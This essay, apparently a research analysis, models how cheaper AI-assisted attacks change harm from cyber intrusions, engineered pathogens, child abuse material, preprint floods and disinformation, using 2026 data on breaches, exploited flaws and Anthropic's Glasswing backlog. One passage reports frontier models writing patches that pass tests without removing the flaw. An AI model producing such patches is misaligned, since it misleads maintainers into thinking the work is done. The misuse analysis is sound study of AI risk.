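Their argument was mostly a forecast, and some of the attacks they tested were still too expensive to use widely. They also wrote only about attackers who want money. A spy or an activist may attack a target that no thief would bother with, so the break-even value is little help in predicting what they will attack. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that researchers had demonstrated most AI-driven attacks on software systems but that criminals weren't yet using them widely. Guo and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers in the short term,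 partly for economic reasons.

### Autumn 2026

According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers had by September 2026 been fixing flaws at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Sceptics could still point to this gap on 3 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its annual report, because its officials hadn't seen a matching rise in the use of flaws in real attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find and use, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long.

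Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the AI agents were using tools a typical attacker would have anyway. But the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. This is close to an attack getting cheaper but no better, and the number of attacks went up. However, the NCSC gave no figures, and it described the attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so organisations may notice a larger share of them than of other attacks.

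Japan's figures are more precise. Companies there have to report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, which publishes monthly counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). Reports rose from 166 in April 2026 to 303 in September, and then to 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) compares the total since April, 2,094, with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year, and says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

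One attack can produce several breach reports. When a company hands its data to a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor, both may report it. A single attack on a Japanese data service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The same article cites a private survey that found 237 breach cases in all of November, far fewer than the regulator's count for half of October. The survey and the regulator may define a case differently, but the gap is a reason not to read the official figures as a fivefold rise in attacks. But the official figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so they also miss some breaches.

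The break-even model predicts that cheaper attacks will reach smaller targets, but the Japanese figures don't show this. Among reports that gave the number of people affected, 94 per cent in April and 93 per cent in October involved 100,000 people or fewer. The test is crude, because a firm with 500 customers and one with 90,000 fall in the same group, and nearly a quarter of the October reports gave no number. But as far as these figures go, attackers were breaching organisations of every size more often, and the mix of sizes hardly changed.

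### A constant share of a growing total

AI has also increased the number of software flaws people find. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the American security company VulnCheck has counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws since January, over twice the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number at 100,222 by 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025 by another organisation's count. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

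The total number of flaws roughly doubled, from 48,150 to 100,222, so 1.4 per cent of it went from about 670 flaws to about 1,400. The steady percentage therefore doesn't show that attackers have gained nothing, because someone defending a computer network has to deal with the number of flaws.

Two direct counts suggest that the monthly number of exploited flaws rose in 2026 but did not double, at least up to August. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 in the first eight months of the year and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several public catalogues of exploited flaws, lists 674 for the same eight months and 852 for 2025. Its monthly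 rate therefore rose from 71 to 84, or by less than a fifth.

Recorded flaws hadn't doubled by August either. They were about 80 per cent above their 2025 rate, and the steepest growth came afterwards. Catalogues also take time to list newly exploited flaws. Even so, the evidence supports "more exploited flaws than last year" much better than "twice as many". Zero Day Clock also warns against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the recorded count without any change in the software. The 1.4 per cent ratio may therefore have stayed steady partly by chance.

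*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's monthly average for "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them, rose only from 8 to 11. The number of already known flaws being exploited rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, calculated by subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws. Most of the growth therefore came from attackers exploiting known flaws more often, which again looks like a fall in cost.

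Zero Day Clock's count of exploited flaws in web publishing software and its plug-ins rose from about 6 a month in 2021 to 26 in 2026, while its count for operating systems barely changed. Many plug-ins have few users, so the rise roughly matches what Carlini and colleagues predicted for obscure software. But the comparison starts before capable language models existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

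Defenders can also fix a flaw once it is recorded. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for the time being, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. If defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them, a rise in recorded flaws can mean less harm later, although a large backlog of flaws is already waiting to be fixed.

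### Does good practice make the difference go away?

Sceptics have a strong counterargument that AI is a distraction. The NCSC said that ordinary good security practice can prevent nearly everything it had seen. If so, the problem is organisations that neglect the basics.

In the break-even model, making an attack less likely to work protects people in two ways. Suppose that each attempt costs $1 and that better security cuts the chance of success from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That alone would cut the number of victims to a tenth, but the break-even value also rises from $100 to $1,000, so most people are no longer worth attacking. Victims fall from 10,000 to 63, and losses from $6 million to about $380,000. Both effects apply whether or not the attacker uses AI.

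However, better security only helps the people who adopt it, so marginal risk depends on the defences people actually have. Suppose that nine-tenths of the million targets adopt the better security and one-tenth don't. At $1 per attempt, 1,000 of the careless 100,000 become victims, as do 57 of the careful 900,000. At the old cost of $100, only 4 of the careless group would have become victims. They were just as careless then, but it rarely harmed them because few of them were worth attacking at that price.

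The reply also depends on attacks staying familiar. The NCSC's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) says that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If AI begins to find ways past good security as well as cheap ways past bad security, attacks will become more likely to succeed as well as cheaper, and the harm will grow faster than any row of the table above suggests.

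## What happens when more people are able to attack?

AI may also allow people who couldn't attack before to do so. How much harm they add depends mainly on how many attackers are already active.

Suppose that in the earlier example of a city where 1,000 people would each fall for a scam once, every gang reaches a random 1 per cent of them in a year. With n gangs, the share who lose money is 1 − 0.99^n. Fifty gangs defraud 395 people and a hundred defraud 634, so the second fifty add 239 victims. But 500 gangs defraud 993, and another 500 can add only 7, because most of the people they defraud would otherwise have lost money to another gang.

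### Capable and willing

The same formula has very different implications for a harm so rare and so large that what matters is whether anybody attempts it at all, such as the release of a deadly engineered virus. If n people are capable of the attack and each is willing with probability p, the expected number who are both is n × p. The chance that there is at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one person in a million willing, the results are:

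| Capable people | Expected number who are also willing | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 30 million | 30 | almost 100% |

Among 30,000 capable people there is probably nobody willing to attack, but among 3 million there is almost certainly somebody. Even in the last row, where the chance of having at least one attacker can hardly rise, the expected number of attackers still grows in proportion to the number of capable people.

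A harm that has hardly ever happened can still get much worse. Weapon recipes may already be so widespread that more copies would add nothing, but the number of attacks is close to zero and could rise.

The absence of attacks also doesn't prove much. With 300,000 capable people, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them is willing to attack. The number of capable people could therefore grow tenfold, and most likely no attack would alert us to the change.

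### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. They might act out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, to extort others, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide.

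In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person could have destroyed civilisation, but hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city. In fact, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so almost nobody who would want to cause such destruction can make one.

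The easier attacks are, the less destructive each one has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Another approach is to reduce the number of willing people. In the table above, halving that number cuts the chance of at least one attacker from 3 to 1.5 per cent when 30,000 people are capable, but only from 95 to 78 per cent when 3 million are. For this reason, Bostrom thinks that closer screening of laboratory staff could help in the first years of a dangerous technology, while few people can use it.

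He expects much less from it as a general remedy, estimating that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, and he treats each order of magnitude (factor of ten) as about equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between killing a million people and killing everybody, the chance that there are enough attackers falls by about 0.3/4, or 7.5 percentage points.

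Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any such technology could be discovered. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the true share of people willing to attack probably isn't fixed. Someone who would press a button in a rage may not spend a year growing bacteria, so the share could rise as attacks get easier. It could also rise if a first attack gave others the idea or if intrusive policing radicalised people.

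Others doubt that the ability to attack will spread. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists the idea that do-it-yourself biology could equip terrorists among the field's "myths". It also quotes a 2003 article's prediction that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". Such predictions have a long history, which is a reason to be cautious about new ones. But the paper came out years before chatbots could guide anyone through a laboratory procedure.

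### Are skilled people as willing as everyone else?

Skill and willingness are probably not independent, although the table assumes they are. Learning to make a virus takes years, and people who finish the training have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the views of Swiss scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Most thought the risk of misuse was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years and that research had been misused on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters of 2001.

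Those letters killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. So training doesn't filter out everyone who would attack. It is also hard to estimate from a single event how often to expect another. When one event has been observed, the usual 95 per cent interval for the expected number in a period of the same length runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

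Suppose that training does filter people well, and only one expert in ten million is willing to attack. The expected number of attackers among 30,000 experts is then 0.003. If AI gives the same ability to 2.97 million untrained people, one in a million of whom is willing, the expected number rises to about 3. This is a thousandfold increase, whereas the increase would be a hundredfold if experts were as willing as everyone else. Spreading scientists' abilities to others therefore looks more dangerous if murderous scientists are rare.

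On the other hand, people who want to commit mass murder may be bad at long, careful projects. If only one in ten of them could finish such a project even with AI's help, the expected number would fall from 3 to 0.3, and the chance of at least one would fall from 95 to 26 per cent.

The standard case is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group whose members included trained scientists. It killed 13 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but as far as anyone knows, its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Bostrom notes that the group sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

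Aum is good evidence that money, scientists and willingness are not enough for a biological attack, and that far fewer people are capable of one than have a biology degree. But it also shows that a violent group can recruit scientists, so the need for training won't exclude every such group. We can't infer from Aum's failures how a similar group would do if an AI system corrected its mistakes. Researchers have begun to study this by giving novices laboratory tasks.

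### When defenders improve too

All of this treats defences as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model two quite different kinds of conflict in which attackers and defenders both invest more. In both models, the extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

One model concerns software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

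A × (1 − D/N)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to find 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25, which is the most the attacker can expect when both sides search equally well. If each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

The other model is of an invasion. The attacker needs a local advantage of, say, two to one to break through, and only a limited number of troops can fit at any one point. Suppose there are ten points to attack and each side has enough troops to fill one of them. The defender has to spread its troops across all ten, while the attacker masses at one and gets 80 per cent of its force through. If both armies are five times larger, the defender can half-fill every point and nobody gets through.

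In this way, a harm can stop growing and then fall, if fully defending a point stops attacks there and defenders eventually have the resources to defend every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second requirement, because ships can't surround themselves with a wall of interceptors. If there is one interceptor for each incoming missile and each interceptor works nine times in ten, then on average one missile gets through from a salvo of 10 and ten get through from a salvo of 100, so doubling the number of missiles and interceptors doubles the damage.

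The ceiling on software attacks also holds only if defenders keep pace with attackers. If defenders have found 50 of the 100 flaws and stop there, and newcomers raise the number attackers find from 20 to 40, the number of usable flaws doubles from 10 to 20. AI could also help defenders, because if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, and defenders have to find them faster than they appear.

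In the model, a flaw is also harmless once a defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Martin reports that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core software in one month in autumn 2026. That is the kind of progress defenders need according to the model, but the AI-assisted attacks that British officials described that November exploited familiar weaknesses. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work. The software model would be a poor guide to such attacks because discovering a dangerous virus first doesn't make anybody immune to it.

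### Who are the new attackers?

The clearest test of whether AI turns beginners into hackers is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and those with technical skills were 1.4 times faster.

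That looks like a larger gain for beginners, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. AI helped beginners most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as some mix of basic skill and motivation to continue. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well behind the best models. Half of the people with AI also had requests refused, which would not happen with an unrestricted model.

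Hughes and colleagues studied criminals' own conversations to reach their finding that low-skilled offenders gain little from AI. They collected 97,895 AI-related forum threads from the three years after ChatGPT's release and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Many people asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safety restrictions, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with them. In a further sample that ran to July 2026, many forum users had adopted Anthropic's Claude models for ordinary programming, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI. Successful criminals may keep quiet, and the study didn't cover organised crime groups or state hackers.

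Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. According to Anthropic, what separates them now is "orchestration", the ability to get AI to carry out and connect the many parts of an attack. The company also found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

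A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted up to August 2026. CyberScoop summarised it as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran a "foundry" for exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* put the cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

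These findings conflict less than they appear to. The 832 accounts were the ones with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so they probably overrepresent ambitious attackers relative to people who tried something once and gave up. Also, students who can run an exploit operation are not novices in RAND's sense. The evidence up to the summer of 2026 is consistent with AI raising people with some skill well above their old level and doing much less for people with none. But a company can see only the users of its own models, and not what they would have done without AI.

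Some people can also attack without learning how, because they buy what they need, and one skilled seller can equip many buyers. The fraud cases in Anthropic (2025), an earlier misuse report, include an AI-powered "carding store" (a shop for stolen payment card details) and a service supplying synthetic identities.

Official reports give more detail about attacks than about attackers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, who could be newcomers or experienced criminals. According to Martin, the agency linked the autumn's attacks to software frameworks that security professionals had built to test defences, run with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A newcomer could plausibly get both the frameworks and the models, but the agency gave no breakdown of who was using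 them, so we can't tell from the rise in attacks how many of the attackers are new.

### Do newcomers add to the harm or share it?

In crowded money-making schemes, newcomers seem mostly to share the existing takings. Hughes and colleagues describe forum members in 2026 who announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work. We would expect this if more people were competing for the same takings, as phishers already do.

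Forum members also reported that freelance programming work was getting harder to find. If that pushes programmers into crime, AI will have increased the number of skilled attackers without teaching anyone to hack.

There is less reason to expect newcomers to displace existing attackers in break-ins to computer systems, because many organisations remain open to attack and a thief who copies a company's data leaves the original for the next thief. Displacement alone wouldn't raise the total number of break-ins, which apparently rose in both Britain and Japan in autumn 2026. This doesn't prove that newcomers are responsible, because established criminals working faster could also have caused the rise.

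Terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible don't compete for victims the way fraudsters do. A second group able to release a deadly virus would add almost as much danger as if it were the only one.

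## When does harm compound instead of levelling off?

Extra work does the most damage when a defence is near its capacity, because it has almost no slack left. AI can therefore make things much worse when the police, or the moderators of a website, are "already overwhelmed", although people often conclude that it can't. Their conclusion would follow if the harm itself were near its ceiling, because more attacks would then add little.

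### How a queue grows

Consider a team that takes down scam websites. It can remove 100 a day on average, and new ones appear at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of days between a site's discovery and its removal is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If each site robs 20 people for every day it stays online, the results are:

| New sites a day | Average time to removal | Sites online at once | Victims a day |
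| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.02 days (29 minutes) | 1 | 20 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 | 180 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 | 380 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 | 1,980 |

A 10 per cent rise from 90 sites to 99 multiplies the number of victims by 11. The same percentage rise from 50 sites to 55 would add about four victims a day. Queues form because arrivals are uneven. A team with plenty of spare time catches up soon after a busy morning, while a team with only 1 per cent of its time to spare may still be catching up days later. The figures depend on assumptions, such as random handling times and a load that stays constant long enough for the queue to settle, but most queues with irregular arrivals get worse in this way near capacity.

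When more than 100 sites arrive a day, the backlog keeps growing. At 110 a day it grows by 10 a day, so after a year 3,650 sites are waiting and a new one stays up for more than five weeks. If arrivals then fall to 90 a day, the team needs another year to clear the backlog.

Most teams would start skipping cases long before that, and then false reports can do harm too. Suppose 90 real scam sites and 110 false reports arrive each day, and the team can't tell them apart without investigating. If it can investigate only 100 of the 200 cases, it removes 45 of the real sites and leaves the other 45 online. Without the false reports, it could have investigated all 90.

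A defence that no longer stops anything is an exception. If the police investigate no bicycle thefts, they can't investigate fewer when the number of reports doubles. The extra thefts still hurt the owners, but they don't weaken the defence further. A team that handles 100 cases out of 10,000 is nearly in this position, since another 10,000 would lower the share it handles only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The fact that a defence is already overwhelmed is therefore a good reason to expect little further damage from overload only when the defence has practically stopped working.

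### When one theft leads to another

Harm compounds when one harmful event causes others. If there are *a* initial events and each event causes *r* further ones on average, the total is a + ar + ar² and so on, which adds up to

total = a / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With 100 initial thefts and r = 0.8, there are 500 thefts in the end. With r = 0.9 there are 1,000. So an increase of one-eighth in r doubles the total, whereas an increase of one-eighth in the number of initial thefts would raise it by only one-eighth.

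This also means that harm can be stable without being at its maximum. If 100 new chains of theft start each month and r stays at 0.8, the number of thefts will settle at 500 a month and could stay there for years, which would look like saturation. But if AI raised r to 0.9, the number would climb to 1,000 a month.

When r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the total grows until something pushes r down. The most basic limit is the supply of targets, and the share reached before growth stops depends on the starting r. In the standard epidemic model, where each target can be hit only once, a chain that starts with r = 1.1 eventually reaches about 18 per cent of the targets, and one that starts with r = 2 reaches about 80 per cent.

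A gang can raise r by reinvesting its profits in more attacks, or by using stolen passwords and personal details to make its next deception more convincing. Other criminals can raise it by copying a method that worked. AI could help with all of these. For example, Carlini and colleagues searched the Enron emails to test how cheaply a thief could find more passwords in data he had already stolen.

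Other things lower r. Victims become wary and warn their friends, banks and governments bring in new rules, and criminals run out of easy targets. But wariness does its own harm if people also stop trusting real evidence. The net effect on r is hard to measure because investigators rarely know which earlier theft made a later one possible. The average can also depend on a few very large events. If 999 thefts lead to no others and one leads to 900 more, r is 0.9, but a small sample would probably miss the one that led to the 900.

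Overload can also raise r. Suppose a thief uses each hijacked account to steal from one more person every two days, on average, until the bank freezes it. If the bank takes one day, r is 0.5 and the total is twice the number of initial thefts. If it takes 1.8 days, r is 0.9 and the total is ten times that number. At two days, r reaches 1. The extra thefts also give the bank more accounts to freeze, which lengthens the delay further.

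### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to the police. The police were struggling with the volume before much AI-generated material had appeared. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, and staff of NCMEC and the platforms. One local officer was responsible for 240 reports a year, all of which required action.

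Officers also had trouble telling which reports mattered. Two reports of a single uploaded image can look the same even if one leads nowhere and the other leads to someone abusing a child. A former officer remembered regularly investigating single-image reports when there were fewer of them, but by the time of the study many went uninvestigated. One single-image report had led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

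Delay could also destroy evidence. Platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days. They had often deleted it by the time the police asked for it, according to *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study. Congress has since extended the period to a year.

These accounts are good evidence that overload has allowed some abuse to continue, but nobody has measured how much. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8 per cent of its reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sexual blackmail. Nobody knows how many more cases investigators would have found in the reports they did not investigate.

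Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. But Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse material in data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing the police could act on. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 of the others involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, or made or tried to make it. That is less than 1 per cent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds.

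Changes in reporting rules can affect these totals more than changes in crime do. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. The total for all categories fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had introduced a way to bundle reports of the same viral content, as the campaign group Fight the New Drug explains.

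The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). About two-thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most extreme category under UK law. But IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the total for AI images and videos together at 8,029, only 14 per cent more than the year before. If the two counts cover the same material, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, so the small rise in the total hid a large shift towards video.

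AI-generated material appeared in only 491 of the IWF's reports in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The charity confirmed 312,030 reports that year. That share doesn't measure how many children AI has harmed who would otherwise have been safe, though someone making the saturation claim could cite how small it is. By the end of 2025, NCMEC knew of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material, and many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

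Some of this harm compounds. NCMEC reports that offenders use AI to turn old images of known victims into new ones, so images already online become a source of further abuse. A blackmail attempt could once fail because the child refused to send a sexual image, but the blackmailer can now generate one and use it as the threat.

New images may also take investigators more time than copies. NCMEC's software automatically recognises files that its staff have already labelled, and 52 per cent of the images platforms reported in 2025 were duplicates. A newly generated image has no match among the labelled files. Grossman and colleagues expected an influx of unique AI images to multiply the tip line's difficulties. Judging by NCMEC's labels, most of those images had not arrived by the end of 2025. Its staff had labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated in three years, while platforms submitted 61.8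 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. Staff may have missed some, since good fakes are hard to recognise.

AI tools for detecting abuse material may so far have added more to the workload than tools for creating it. An officer in New Mexico testified that his department's tips from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that many lacked essential evidence or described no crime. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* says officers suspect that Meta's AI over-reports so that the company can avoid penalties under the new law. Amazon's 1.1 million reports are a clearer case of AI development producing tips that nobody could use, though NCMEC says the company's reporting improved in early 2026. Neither example includes a count of the children whom police reached later, or never, as a result.

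### A backlog of software flaws

Programmers face a similar queue, although most of the people adding to it are trying to help. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models to find flaws before attackers do. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck made from Anthropic's public register of the results as of 2 November. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

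Anthropic (2026) counts more fixes, 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed", whereas Anthropic also counts repairs that maintainers released without replying to the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many flaws have a repair, but even by that measure 88 per cent had none.

The backlog has also been growing. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. From then until 2 November it reported about 21 more a day and maintainers fixed about 3 a day, so the backlog tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Part of the growth is ordinary delay, because a good repair takes time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic had added 4,613 of the register's 7,349 entries since 8 September, and the fixes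 for those may not have arrived yet.

Finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to validate findings was holding it back. The new service lets maintainers ask for a scan and check the results themselves, which moves work from Anthropic's queue to theirs.

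The effect is easiest to see at curl. This data transfer tool runs on phones, cars and games consoles and has perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the backlog grew unless the team handled them about as fast as they came in. In November Anthropic's service sent curl 45 supposed security flaws in one email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged 5 to be security flaws, 36 to be ordinary bugs and 3 not to be bugs. It found the remaining one so wrong that the suggested repair would have created the flaw it described.

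The 36 bugs were still worth fixing, and a repaired flaw is gone for good. Unlike a flood of attacks, a flood of accurate reports may therefore leave everyone safer once the programmers have caught up. In the meantime, the flood has changed how curl protects its users. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This lets more people help with the work, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the repair.

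So far the measured effect is mostly delay. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. That doesn't show how many flaws in the backlog attackers will find first, a question VulnCheck has also raised. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's register rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, and many were presumably flaws that somebody else had already reported. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools can find them too. AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn, but British officials said they used familiar weaknesses, so the rise doesn't show that attackers were already finding the flaws in the backlog.

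AI could shorten the queue if it could also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. Both had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six flaws are a small sample, and newer models have replaced both. But a repair that only looks right would be worse than a delay, because the maintainer would stop working on the problem.

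### A limit on scientific papers

On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, responded to overload by limiting each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. It said monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

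Those figures show a heavier workload, but they don't measure damage to science or how much longer papers had to wait. The cap can also delay good papers, since someone with three to submit in one month must hold one back until the next. Submissions kept growing despite the cap and reached 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without it, but a limit on each person can't prevent a rise in the number of people who submit.

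## Does cheaper and more plentiful AI content make disinformation worse?

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation also includes honest mistakes. Many people expected AI to produce a flood of both. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied with a version of the saturation claim. In their view, a larger supply of falsehoods increases consumption only if falsehoods were scarce before or some people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find, and they saw no evidence of either. They argued that falsehoods already cost little to make and usually nothing to read, and that many went unnoticed. Anyone who wanted a story to suit their politics could already find one, because the details matter less than the broad narrative the story supports.

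Simon and colleagues agree with AI as Normal Technology that the bottleneck for disinformation is reaching people, because attention is limited and a falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it. They doubt that better-made falsehoods would change much, since most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see these falsehoods.

Simon and colleagues stress that the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and that a small group of very active users consumes most of it. The harm could therefore still grow a great deal if AI makes falsehoods easier to distribute or more persuasive, or makes more people want them. Their claim is in effect that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce when production was never the bottleneck, so it holds only if AI doesn't also change distribution, persuasiveness or demand.

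Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They point out that conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. That is a good reason to think demand matters, but it doesn't show what extra supply would do, because supply hardly differs between those countries. They also cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation outweighed reliable information. Harm can grow a lot before that point. If 5 per cent of what people read is false, and false content becomes twice as appealing relative to the rest, its share rises to about 9.5 per cent.

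Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere. In a footnote, they leave out chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, a scenario they called "entirely speculative" in 2023.

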